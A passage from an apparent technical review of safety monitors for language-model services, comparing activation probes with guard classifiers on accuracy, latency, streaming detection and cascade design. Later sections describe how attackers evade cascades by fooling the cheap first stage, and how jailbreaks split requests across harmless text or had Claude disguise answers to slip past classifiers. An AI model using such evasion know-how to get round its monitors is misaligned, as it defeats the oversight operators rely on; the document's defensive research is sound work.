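The probes' failure came largely from their training data. On the three models tested, probes trained on the matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on held-out pairs. However, a word-count model trained on the pairs reached 0.955, so many of the prompts could still be classified by wording alone. Word-count models trained on the original 200 prompts had done even worse than probes trained on the same prompts, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57.

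Schwarz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check the labels but did not compare guard models on these pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol classified each request separately, using a written definition of harm, and its labels matched Schwarz's on 94% of the 900 requests. A large language model can therefore make most of these distinctions from the text alone, although it costs far more to run than a probe or a small guard model. The pairs are synthetic, in English and labelled by one person, so the rates do not predict how many legitimate users a live service would block.

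### Guard models on harmless look-alikes

Many guard models also raise false alarms on harmless text that resembles harmful text. One example is Google's ShieldGemma, the nine-billion-parameter classifier that combined a high AUROC with low recall in Llorente-Saguer's April 2026 benchmark. When its threshold was set to flag only 1% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, it caught between 14.5% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts, depending on their source.

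How well a classifier recognises harmless prompts that look harmful can depend on the benchmark. WildGuard did almost perfectly in Llorente-Saguer's benchmark, where a third of the harmless prompts came from XSTest. But Sadhu and colleagues found that it flagged 75% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Only the first result used a threshold fitted to the test, which may explain part of the difference.

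The same is true of probes. Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. A low false positive rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will treat biologists or security testers.

Guards that reason before answering can do well on XSTest. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flagged 4.8% of the benchmark's harmless prompts and had a higher F1 than the guards compared with it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an even lower false positive rate for a guard that does this reasoning internally. Guards may therefore not need written reasoning to avoid flagging harmless prompts that contain alarming words, though XSTest does not show whether a guard that reasons internally could apply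 a changed rule.

### Which weaknesses are peculiar to probes

The weakness most specific to probes is that they can miss harm that the protected model can identify. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models recognised harmful prompts when asked, but probes on the models' activations missed most of those prompts.

What a probe misses also depends on the model it monitors. When one dataset of hidden instructions was left out of training, Fomin's probe detected 98.9% of those instructions on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. An operator who changes the protected model therefore needs to repeat the tests on unfamiliar data, even if the new probe is trained on the same examples.

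Probes and small guard models can both react to wording or subject instead of harm, lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, and fail to adjust when a rule changes. Replacing a probe with a small guard model does not reliably fix any of these problems.

Comparisons on public benchmarks can therefore favour whichever detector was trained on similar data. Even when both detectors were trained on the benchmark's own examples, as in ADTGuard's comparison, the scores measure accuracy only on familiar data. These problems affect the comparisons by McKenzie and colleagues and in Anthropic's 2025 study less, because both teams tested on data from unfamiliar sources.

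Even a fair test on unfamiliar sources can miss the problem Schwarz found if its harmless prompts are about different subjects from its harmful ones. If Anthropic's probe on Claude Sonnet 4 responds partly to the subject, that would explain why it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier built on Haiku 4.5 did.

Running a word-count model on the same test is a check that takes little compute. If the word-count model scores nearly as well as the detectors, the test cannot show that any of them recognises harm. Sadhu and colleagues found that word counts were enough to solve four of seven public benchmarks for compliance with written rules.

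## How quickly can each detector act while a model is answering?

A detector can keep a user waiting before the first token of the answer, while the model is writing, and when a doubtful case goes to another detector. An operator could withhold the whole answer until a detector has checked it, but the wait would be long. When Wei and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one A800 graphics processor, the model took 19.3 seconds to read a 1,000-token prompt and write 1,024 tokens. Chat services usually show text as the model writes it, so the detector has to check the text as fast as the model produces it.

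### Before the answer starts

A probe adds almost nothing to the time the protected model needs to read the prompt. A probe on a middle layer, such as Google DeepMind's, can score a token while the later layers are still running. A linear probe on all layers can add each layer's contribution to its score as the model runs, leaving only the last layer's to add at the end.

A separate classifier needs its own pass over the text, but it can start at the same moment on other hardware. The user then waits only if the classifier finishes last:

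extra wait = max(0, T_classifier − T_model)

T_model is the time the protected model takes to produce its first token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues conclude that small classifiers need not delay that token, because they are much smaller than the protected model and can run in parallel with it.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* gives a less favourable formula, which adds up the times for a filter on the request, the model, a filter on the answer and two network trips. With 70 milliseconds per filter, 500 for the model and 10 per trip, the user waits 660 milliseconds, compared with 500 for a probe that runs alongside the model. The formula applies to a service that starts the model only after the request has passed the filter and checks the answer only when it is complete. Starting the request filter and the model together would save 70 milliseconds.

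The suffix probe and the retrained final layer can delay the first token because the protected model has to read the added question. This reading has to happen on the protected model's own hardware, whereas a separate classifier can run elsewhere.

### While the model writes

A probe scores each new token during the same forward pass that the model uses to generate the next one. A separate classifier receives a token only after the model has produced it, and must then run at least one forward pass of its own to score it.

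In practice the lag is usually longer, because classifiers check several tokens at a time, as the exchange classifier built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues does. If a model writes a token every 19 milliseconds and the classifier checks every 32 tokens, the check starts about 0.6 seconds after the first token in a batch is written. The operator can hold each batch until it passes, which makes the text appear in bursts, or show the text immediately, which may let some harmful text reach the user.

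Suffix probes are poorly suited to checking an answer during generation, because the protected model would have to process the suffix again at every check. A 120-token suffix every 100 tokens would more than double the number of tokens it processes during the answer.

Detectors that read activations can still slow the model down. Wei and colleagues' detector, ADTGuard, checks every token before releasing it. This added 2.33 milliseconds per token and raised the total time from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or 12%. The added time hardly changed between prompts of 128 and 2,048 tokens. The slowdown is large for a detector with only 0.2% as many parameters as the model it monitors, probably because a graphics processor spends some fixed time on each step, however small the calculation.

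### When a second detector steps in

Sending doubtful cases to a larger classifier delays only those cases. If 5% of requests go to a classifier that takes 70 milliseconds, the average delay across all requests is 3.5 milliseconds, but each request in that 5% waits the full 70.

The wait can be much longer if the classifier first runs late in a conversation, because it must process all the earlier text. A classifier that has run from the start has cached its earlier results and needs to process only the new tokens. During the wait, the operator must either pause the answer or let it continue without the stronger detector's check.

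### Measured times and their limits

| Detector | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 50 ms | RTX 3090 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 74 ms | RTX 3090 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 90 ms | RTX 3090 |
| Linear probe, sharing the model's pass | 4 ms | RTX 3070 Mobile |
| Same probe, with a pass of its own | 26 ms | RTX 3070 Mobile |
| Probe with 12.6 million parameters | under 1 ms | Not stated |

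Llorente-Saguer published the first five figures in April 2026. They understate the probe's advantage because it ran on the slower processor, in a laptop. But the figure of 26 milliseconds for a separate pass applies to models of around one billion parameters, and running a 70-billion-parameter model just to obtain activations would take far longer.

The last figure comes from *Safety Beyond the Interface* (September 2026), which compares it with 50 to 500 milliseconds for generating an answer. It also quotes measurements by Albrethsen and colleagues in which different guard models take from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, so no single speed is typical of guard models.

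The linear probe only computes maximums and one weighted sum, so very little of its 4 milliseconds can be arithmetic. Most of the time is probably spent getting the activations out of the model. This delay is harmless once per prompt, but running the probe at every token of a 1,000-token answer would add four seconds. Checking an answer as the model writes it therefore requires faster software than this research code.

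These timings are a poor guide to the delay in a large service. In the laboratory, a classifier handles one short prompt at a time and spends much of its time reading its weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, an eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which an RTX 3090 reads in about 17 milliseconds. A large service reads the weights once for many users' requests, which is more efficient, but a request may have to wait to be processed.

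To read a long prompt of 100,000 tokens, an eight-billion-parameter classifier needs at least 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which take at least four seconds on a processor that sustains 400 trillion per second. The user might not notice this delay, because a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 35 seconds to read the same prompt on the same hardware.

The uncertain part of a probe's delay is the time it takes to move the activations. Large models run on several processors at once, and passing activations to the one that runs the probe can take longer than computing the score. Operators also care about their slowest requests, but none of these studies reports how the delay varies under heavy load.

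### Training on whole exchanges to judge unfinished ones

Speed is of little use if the detector cannot judge half an answer, and its training labels do not mark where the harm begins.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain the problem using two exchanges with the same harmless beginning. Exchange A then turns harmful and is labelled 1, while exchange B stays harmless and is labelled 0. A model's activations depend only on the tokens so far, so during the shared beginning the probe receives the same activations in both exchanges and must give the same score. If the probe predicts a probability p of harm, the loss in ordinary training is −ln p for A and −ln(1 − p) for B. The sum is smallest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to give the harmless beginning a 50% probability of harm.

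Their solution has two parts. The probe's raw score at each token is z_t = w·h_t + b, and training uses the average of the latest 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token in a 16-token window scores 10 and the other fifteen score −3, the average is about −2.2, so the one high score does not make the text look harmful. The training error excludes the first 15 positions, where the window is not yet full. Exchanges shorter than 16 tokens get a single score, averaged over all their tokens.

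The other part is a softmax-weighted loss, which gives positions with high scores more influence:

loss = Σ_t a_t × error_t, with a_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

Here error_t is the ordinary penalty at position t. The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. A very small τ puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large τ weights all positions equally. Anthropic used τ = 1.

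Suppose each exchange has 120 scored positions, of which the first 100 are shared. The last 20 have an average score of +3 in A and −3 in B. The table adds up the losses of A and B for two ways of scoring the shared beginning:

| Score for the shared beginning | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0, undecided | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| −3, harmless | 2.60 | 0.13 |

Training lowers the loss, so equal weights push the probe towards "undecided", while softmax weights push it towards the correct answer, "harmless". In A, the 100 harmless positions together have only 1.2% of the weight.

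The probe would still be penalized if it scored everything as harmless. The weights in each exchange add up to 1, so if all of A scored −3, A's loss would be 3.05.

Softmax weighting also penalizes false alarms more than equal weighting does. If five positions in B rose to +3, its loss would go from 0.05 to 0.17 with equal weights but to 2.89 with softmax weights. This suits a live service, where one false alarm is enough to stop an answer. Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because a confident "harmless" at the start of A would then count as much as a confident "harmful" later.

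### What happened when the team removed each part

On the recorded attacks, averaging and softmax weights each improved the probe, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens was best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse.

The team also tried two losses from Anthropic's first classifier paper, but softmax weights with averaging beat both. The first loss uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each position, which matches how a live detector behaves. This can make training difficult because only the highest-scoring position affects it. The second starts with ordinary token predictions and gradually shifts to the running maximum.

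Probes that read fewer layers consistently missed more attacks, so an operator who uses a single layer to save time or data transfer loses some accuracy.

Wei and colleagues instead address the labelling problem by estimating where the harm begins. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful answer has the target 1. After each round, they look at where the detector's risk score rose and shift the targets towards that pattern. If three quarters of the rise came at token 50 and the rest at token 60, the final targets are 0 up to token 49, 0.75 from token 50 to 59, and 1 from token 60. On one benchmark, this reduced false alarms from 137 to 38 but increased missed harmful answers from 10 to 31.

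### Keeping the score up to date

Anthropic's live probe updates a moving average with each new token's score, so each update takes the same few operations however long the answer is.

The running update that Kramár and colleagues use for attention probes also takes a constant amount of computation per token. The probe's output is the sum of the weighted scores divided by the sum of the weights, where a token's weight is e raised to its importance. Each new token adds one term to each sum. Suppose two tokens each have importance 0 and score −1. The sums are −2 and 2, and the average is −1. A third token with importance 3 and score 5 adds 100.4 to the weighted scores and 20.1 to the weights, so the new average is 98.4 / 22.1, or about 4.5. The update lowers each older token's share of the total weight from 50% to under 5% without reprocessing either token.

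Even with a cache, a language-model classifier's work per token and memory use grow with the length of the exchange.

### How early the alarms come

*When Do Model Internals Help?* also tested its detectors on unfinished answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The detectors checked each answer every 32 characters, and the first score above the threshold counted as an alarm. The test had 346 harmful and 172 safe answers:

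| Detector | Harmful answers caught | Typical position of the first alarm | Safe answers with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |
| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Mean probe | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Attention probe | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |

The position is the median share of the answer already written when the detector raises an alarm, counting only the harmful answers it caught. In a 1,000-token harmful answer, Qwen3Guard would typically raise an alarm around token 34 and the rolling probe around token 143.

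Qwen3Guard caught 12 more harmful answers than the rolling probe, but it flagged ten safe answers, compared with three for the probe. Numbers this small could differ by chance, and the team set the thresholds with only 28 safe answers. The safe answers were responses to jailbreak prompts, so the false alarm rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B did far worse than Qwen3Guard, although the two were almost equally accurate on complete answers. Its training used only complete answers, while Qwen3Guard-Stream's training included information about where answers become unsafe. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked answers every ten tokens instead of once at the end. Llama Guard 4's F1 on one benchmark fell from 92.4 to 85.5, while Qwen3Guard-Stream's fell only from 93.4 to 92.8. ADTGuard had the highest streaming F1 on four of five benchmarks.

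The rolling probe avoids much of this problem because its score is the highest 16-token average so far. That score never falls, so if any check during the answer raises an alarm, a single check at the end would raise it too. With a last-token probe, each check scores a different token and is another chance for a false alarm.

An early alarm may still come too late to stop the harm. *When Do Model Internals Help?* did not record where the harmful content began, so an alarm 14% of the way through an answer could come before or after it. Some early alarms are also based on the request alone. In tests on answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the fine-tuned classifier flagged 62% of the harmful ones before the answer had begun, but it also flagged 26% of the safe ones.

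The rolling probe, which read the 32-billion-parameter model's activations, did worse on those answers. It flagged 77% of the harmful ones and 8% of the safe ones, compared with 93% and 18% for Qwen3Guard.

Models that reason before answering give a detector more time. In an exploratory test with a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team tried to predict from the hidden reasoning whether the answer would be harmful. The rolling probe, again using activations from the larger model, had an AUROC of 0.70. The two text classifiers scored about 0.5 when given only the prompt, and 0.67 and 0.65 when also given the reasoning. The extra warning therefore came mainly from access to the reasoning. It was weak, since the probe and the better text classifier each caught only about a quarter of the harmful answers in advance at their chosen thresholds.

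## When does it pay to send uncertain cases to a larger classifier?

A probe costs almost nothing to run, but a good language-model classifier is usually more accurate. Operators can combine the two in a cascade, where a cheap detector checks all traffic and a costlier one checks only some of it. The escalation rate is the share of traffic that reaches the costlier detector.

### What a cascade costs

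Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula:

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

Here f is the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on, which is the first stage's FPR at its escalation threshold. f excludes harmful cases because they make up a negligible part of real traffic. A high FPR at this stage only increases computing costs.

For a protected model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives these costs as shares of the model's own computation:

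| First stage | Second stage | 1% escalated | 5% escalated | 20% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8 billion parameters | 0.11% | 0.57% | 2.3% |
| 1-billion classifier | 8 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Linear probe | 70 billion | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 1-billion classifier | 70 billion | 2.4% | 6.4% | 21% |

Checking everything with the eight-billion-parameter classifier would take 11% as much compute as running the protected model. If a probe checks everything first and escalates 5% of cases, the second stage uses less than half that much compute, even if it is as large as the protected model.

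When the first stage is a language model, it can account for most of the cost. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade from two language models. The smaller model cost about a third as much as the larger and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, this cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger model on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the published figure. Even with no escalation, this cascade would save only about two thirds of the cost of running the larger model on everything. A probe with the same 10% escalation rate would save 90%.

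A cascade saves money only if

first-stage cost < (1 − f) × second-stage cost

The same condition applies to time when the stages run one after the other. The cascade in *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) does not meet it. The first stage, a text classifier based on word statistics, took 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the second, a model with 322 million parameters, took 22 milliseconds on an AI accelerator. Only 7 of 130 requests needed the second stage, but the cascade averaged 42 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as sending every request straight to the larger model. It did keep about 95% of requests off the accelerator.

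The formula also holds only if escalated exchanges are of average length. If 1% of exchanges reach the second stage and these are ten times as long as the average, the second stage costs 10% of what it would cost to run on every exchange. Escalated exchanges can easily be longer than average when the probe takes a maximum over tokens, because such probes raise more false alarms on long texts.

### Escalating everything above one threshold

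The simplest rule treats every case below a threshold as harmless and sends the rest to the second stage, which decides. Suppose the probe passes on 98% of harmful cases and the second stage catches 90% of those. The recall of the whole system is then

0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%

Of 1,000 harmful cases, the probe drops 20 and the second stage misses 98 of the remaining 980. A better second stage could recover some of the 98, but not the 20 that the probe doesn't pass on. Under this rule, even a perfect second stage would leave recall at 98%.

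How much accuracy the cascade loses depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose the second stage, running alone, would catch 90% of harmful cases and flag 0.1% of harmless ones, and the probe escalates 98% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones:

| | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 90% | 0.1% |
| Cascade, same mistakes | 90% | 0.1% |
| Cascade, unrelated mistakes | 88.2% | 0.005% |

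If the probe and the second stage make the same mistakes, the harmful cases the probe drops are ones the second stage would have missed anyway. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cascade loses 1.8 points of recall but also removes 95% of the false alarms. The operator can then lower the second stage's threshold, which raises recall but brings back some false alarms, and the result may be a better detector than the second stage alone.

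In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that in some settings their cascade had a slightly higher log-space AUROC than its second-stage classifier had alone. That classifier was the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, fully fine-tuned as a classifier, and it costs as much to run as the protected model. The researchers think the probe, with a low enough threshold, removes many more of the classifier's false alarms than of its correct ones.

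The best first stages were the EMA probe and the design with one retrained final layer. Each cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy, and both outperformed the small separate models as first stages at every level of computation. The second stage is so large that a tenfold reduction still leaves computation at about 10% of the protected model's.

The choice between these two first stages depends on the compute budget. If the budget is 10% of the protected model's computation, the retrained layer uses 4.25% and leaves enough to escalate 5.75% of traffic. If the budget is 5%, the retrained layer leaves enough to escalate only 0.75%, while the EMA probe, which is assumed to use 0.1%, leaves enough for 4.9%. This explains why the retrained layer generally did better, but the probe did better when the budget was below 5%.

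Escalating too few cases can make the cascade worse than its first stage alone. If the threshold is so high that the probe sends only 80% of harmful cases to the larger classifier, the cascade's recall cannot exceed 80%, however many false alarms the operator accepts. The probe alone could reach a higher recall with a lower threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observed this effect at high thresholds. They suggest using the first stage's score in the final verdict, or letting the first stage also decide the cases it rates as clearly harmful.

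### Trusting the probe at both extremes

Kramár and colleagues use a rule of the second kind, with two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

| Probe score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| t₀ or below | Harmless |
| Between t₀ and t₁ | The language model decides |
| t₁ or above | Harmful |

The upper threshold saves little computation on live traffic, because few cases score that high when harm is rare. It matters more for accuracy. With a single threshold, the language model can overrule any of the probe's alarms, including correct ones. On known jailbreaks, for example, Google DeepMind's selected probe missed fewer attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it caught some attacks that Flash missed. The upper threshold preserves such alarms if the probe's score is high enough. However, the language model then doesn't check the probe's most confident false alarms, and attacks that score below t₀ still get through.

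In Google DeepMind's tests, the selected probe combined with Flash had a lower weighted error than either had alone. Sending Flash more prompts than the optimal number increased the error. Flash was also a better second stage than Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

The gain comes from which prompts the cascade sends to Flash. Sending a random 8% of prompts would have given an expected error of 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%, barely below the probe's 2.64% and well above Flash's 2.04%. To beat both detectors, the cascade has to use Flash mainly on prompts that the probe gets wrong and Flash gets right.

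The fourth version of the paper still gives inconsistent figures for the share of prompts this cascade escalates. The caption of the main results chart and the explanation of the error bars give 8%, while the appendix on thresholds gives about 3%. The introduction puts the cascade's cost at about a fiftieth of Flash's, which would fit a rate of 2% if the escalated prompts were of average length. A higher rate could fit that cost if they were shorter than average, but the paper does not say whether they were. All three rates are below 10%.

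The results suggest that the cascade is about as accurate as Flash at a small fraction of the cost. The evidence that it is more accurate is weak. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars overlap at most settings. They also tried many thresholds and plotted the results on the test data, so the lowest error is probably a little lower than it would be on new prompts. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter.

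### Finding the two thresholds

One way to set the thresholds is to take the probe's usual threshold t and escalate every case that scores between t − δ and t + δ, with a larger δ for a larger budget. Kramár and colleagues call this simple but suboptimal, since the best band may extend further on one side of t than on the other.

Their better method sorts labelled prompts by the probe's score and starts from a cascade that sends everything to the language model. It then hands prompts to the probe from both ends of the list, calling those at the bottom harmless and those at the top harmful. Each handover saves one call to the language model and changes the number of errors. In this made-up example with eight prompts, the language model alone makes two errors:

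| Rank by probe score | Truth | Language model's verdict | Change in errors if the probe says "harmless" | Change in errors if the probe says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Harmless | Harmless | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Harmless | Harmful | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Harmless | Harmless | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | Harmful | Harmful | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | Harmless | Harmless | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | Harmful | Harmful | +1 | 0 |
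| 7 | Harmful | Harmless | 0 | −1 |
| 8 (highest) | Harmful | Harmful | +1 | 0 |

Letting the probe decide prompts 1 to 3, at the bottom of its ranking, removes one error, and letting it decide prompts 6 to 8, at the top, removes the other. Only prompts 4 and 5 still go to the language model, and the cascade makes no errors. The probe alone would make at least one, because it ranks a harmful prompt below a harmless one.

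The total change is the sum of the changes at the two ends, so the method can work out each end separately. For any budget, it hands over the stretch of prompts that adds the least error per call saved. Sorting is the slowest step, so the method works for large datasets. Each error has the same weight as in the team's overall error measure. The core of this method came from Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other models, and the team checked and edited it.

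To meet an exact budget, an operator may need to mix two pairs of thresholds, for example by using one pair for 70% of prompts and the other for 30%. Attackers can exploit this by resending a prompt until it gets the more lenient pair. The setting with the lowest error never requires mixing.

More elaborate systems can include a separate model trained to decide which cases to escalate, or a first stage trained to be uncertain about the cases that should be escalated. Kramár and colleagues note that these systems might do better but are harder to train. Their own method works with any probe that has already been trained.

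### Averaging the two scores

Once the second stage has scored a case, discarding the probe's score wastes information. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combine the raw scores of two detectors, before the sigmoid function converts them to probabilities:

z = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂

The test used the same roughly 7,000 recorded attacks on Claude, cut to at most 20,000 tokens, and every system was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe and the classifier built on Haiku 4.5 together missed far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller language model brought only a modest gain, although the smaller model costs vastly more to run than the probe.

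The team chose the weight α on the test attacks, which favours the combinations. But equal weights did almost as well as the best ones for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so this choice probably explains little of the gain.

Averaging helps most when the detectors' errors are unrelated. Suppose each score equals the right value plus a random error with variance s², and the two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average's error is then

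s² × (1 + r) / 2

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance when r = 0.9, 25% when r = 0.5, and half when r = 0.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how similar the detectors were with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two detectors rank the same cases. For n cases it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a case's two ranks. If one detector ranks five attacks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σ d² = 4 and ρ = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

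The Haiku classifier's ranking of the attacks correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller language model's, even though all three detectors were trained on similar data. This is probably because the two classifiers work from the text, while the probe uses Claude Sonnet 4's activations. The team measured these correlations only on jailbreak attempts, so they don't show whether the detectors also raise false alarms on different harmless requests.

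Running the Haiku classifier on everything would remove the reduction in computation, so the team also tested a cascade. The probe scores the whole exchange as the model writes, and the Haiku classifier runs only if the score exceeds a threshold. The system then averages the two scores. This cascade let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used up to 100 times less computation. Since the probe uses negligible computation, a hundredfold reduction means about 1% of the traffic used to measure computation reached the classifier.

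Averaging raw scores can give a very different result from averaging probabilities. Suppose the probe's raw score is −6, a probability of 0.2%, and the classifier's is +2, a probability of 88%. The average of the probabilities is 44%, but the average of the raw scores is −2, a probability of only 12%. Averaging raw scores can let an extreme score from one detector outweigh a moderate score from the other. The escalation threshold limits this problem because cases with very low probe scores never reach the averaging step.

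McKenzie and colleagues averaged the probe's and the language model's probabilities in their cascades for detecting high-stakes conversations. They also tried taking the higher of the two or using only the language model's, but averaging worked most consistently. The cascade with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B sent only 40% of conversations to that model, yet matched the AUROC it achieved when it read all of them, a 2.5-fold saving. For language models that outperformed the probe on their own, the cascade typically matched their performance at a third to a half of the cost.

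Combining the probe with a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Gemma model improved the result, even though that model did worse than the probe on its own. But averaging the probe with the prompted version of the same model lowered the AUROC far below the probe's own. Equal weights are therefore risky when one detector is poor or its scores are on a different scale.

No cascade beat the best language model, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though some came close with much less computation. Averaging adds little if the second stage is already much more accurate than the probe. These results are all AUROCs on test sets in which half the conversations were high-stakes, so they do not measure a cascade's recall at a very low FPR.

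### Where to put the band when harm is rare

McKenzie and colleagues escalated the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. To escalate 10%, they escalated those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. They chose the median instead of a score of 0.5 because the probe's scores were poorly calibrated. An operator can also calculate the median from recent traffic without knowing which conversations are high-stakes.

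This works when half the cases are positive, because the median score then falls roughly at the boundary between positive and negative cases. In live traffic, where almost all requests are harmless, the median is the score of a typical harmless request.

Suppose harmless cases have scores that follow a bell curve around 0, harmful cases have scores that follow one around 3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The probe's AUROC is then 0.98:

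| | Half of cases harmful | One in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Range of the middle 10% | 1.1 to 1.9 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Share of harmful cases in the middle 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of harmful cases in the top 10% | 20% | 96% |

When half the cases in the data are harmful, a probe with a threshold of 1.5 makes more than half of its errors in the middle 10% of scores, so it makes sense to escalate those cases. When one case in 10,000 is harmful, the same rule would escalate almost nothing but ordinary requests, and only one in a thousand of the harmful cases would reach the second stage, so the band has to move to the top of the score range. McKenzie and colleagues themselves advise against using the median band in deployment.

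Recalibrating the scores would not be enough. A score of 1.5 means a 50% chance of harm in the data where half the cases are harmful, but only a 0.01% chance in the live traffic. If the operator escalated only live cases with a roughly even chance of harm, it would start at scores near 4.6, and about 94% of harmful cases would score too low to be escalated.

The better question is whether a check is worth its price. Leaving false alarms aside, escalation pays when

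chance of harm > cost of a check / (second-stage recall × value of stopping the harm)

If a second-stage check costs $0.001 and catches 90% of harm, and stopping one harmful answer is worth $100, it pays to escalate any case with more than about a 0.001% chance of harm. In the example, this means escalating every case that scores above 0.77, which includes 99% of harmful cases and 22% of harmless ones. If stopping harm were worth more, as with biological weapons, it would pay to escalate even more cases.

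Published escalation rates also depend on the mix of cases. Google DeepMind's paper lists 33,000 ordinary prompts and about 17,000 jailbreak prompts in its test data. If the team calculated its escalation rate on these prompts, the same thresholds could give a very different rate on live traffic. An operator can measure the real rate without labels by running the probe on its own traffic and calculating the share of scores that fall between the thresholds.

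### Escalation within a probe

The second stage can be a little extra computation in the same probe instead of a language model. As McKenzie and colleagues describe, Oldfield and colleagues (2025) built a probe that starts with a linear probe's weighted sum and can add terms that multiply activations together. It adds these terms only when a case is doubtful.

The extra terms can capture combinations that a linear probe cannot, such as two activations that indicate harm only when both are high. For a model with 8,192 activations per token, multiplying every pair of activations would give about 34 million terms. That would take about 100 million operations per token, less than 1% of what an eight-billion-parameter classifier needs.

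A design in which both stages read the same activations avoids running a second model. But the two stages are likely to share more mistakes than a probe and a separate language model do, which would reduce the gain from combining the two stages.

### An attacker needs to fool only the first stage

The main objection to cascades is that attackers only need to get past the weakest part. The language model never checks a harmful request that is disguised well enough to get a low score from the probe. If attackers got half of their harmful requests past the probe, recall in the earlier example would fall from 88% to 45%, and a better second stage could raise it to at most 50%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a small weakness in the first stage on ordinary test data could give attackers a significant advantage.

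The offline results from Anthropic's two comparisons provide little evidence about this danger, because the attackers could not adapt to the detectors. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence. Averaging does not solve the problem, since it applies only to cases that have passed the first stage.

The threshold for escalating a case can be much lower than the threshold for blocking it. In their cascade of two language models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first threshold low enough that the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming reached the second model, along with about 10% of all traffic. With a probe in front of an eight-billion-parameter classifier, raising the escalation rate from 5% to 10% adds only about 0.6% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. A low threshold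 protects against attacks that resemble known ones, but an attack disguised in a new way may still score below it.

Attackers also have to get a useful harmful answer out of the protected model, which is harder than getting one prompt past a filter. A probe that scores every token can trigger escalation at any point in that answer. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks can defeat linear probes, and they recommend using a probe as one of several layers of defence. Many of these attacks, however, require access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed service do not have.

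An operator can also run the larger classifier on a random sample of the traffic that the probe labels harmless. Checking 1% of this traffic would stop few attacks, but it could reveal a common way of evading the probe, and the operator could then retrain the probe. The sample would be much less useful against a single careful attacker.

The most direct response is to let skilled people attack the complete cascade and pay them for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic did this with a system that used a probe as its first stage, before publishing its 2026 results.

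## What happened when probes and classifiers were combined in live services?

Anthropic has published the fullest account of a company moving from language-model classifiers to a probe backed by a language-model classifier. Its first system, from January 2025, used one language model to read the request and another to read the answer as Claude wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that it also increased compute by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which limited where Anthropic could use it.

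### From two language models to a probe

Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak (a method that works on most questions in a dangerous field) against the first system. Further testing showed that attackers could also evade the system by spreading a request in pieces through harmless text, or by getting Claude to disguise its answer, as in the riddle about hydrochloric acid.

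Such attacks also made Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues still consider the attacks worrying, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

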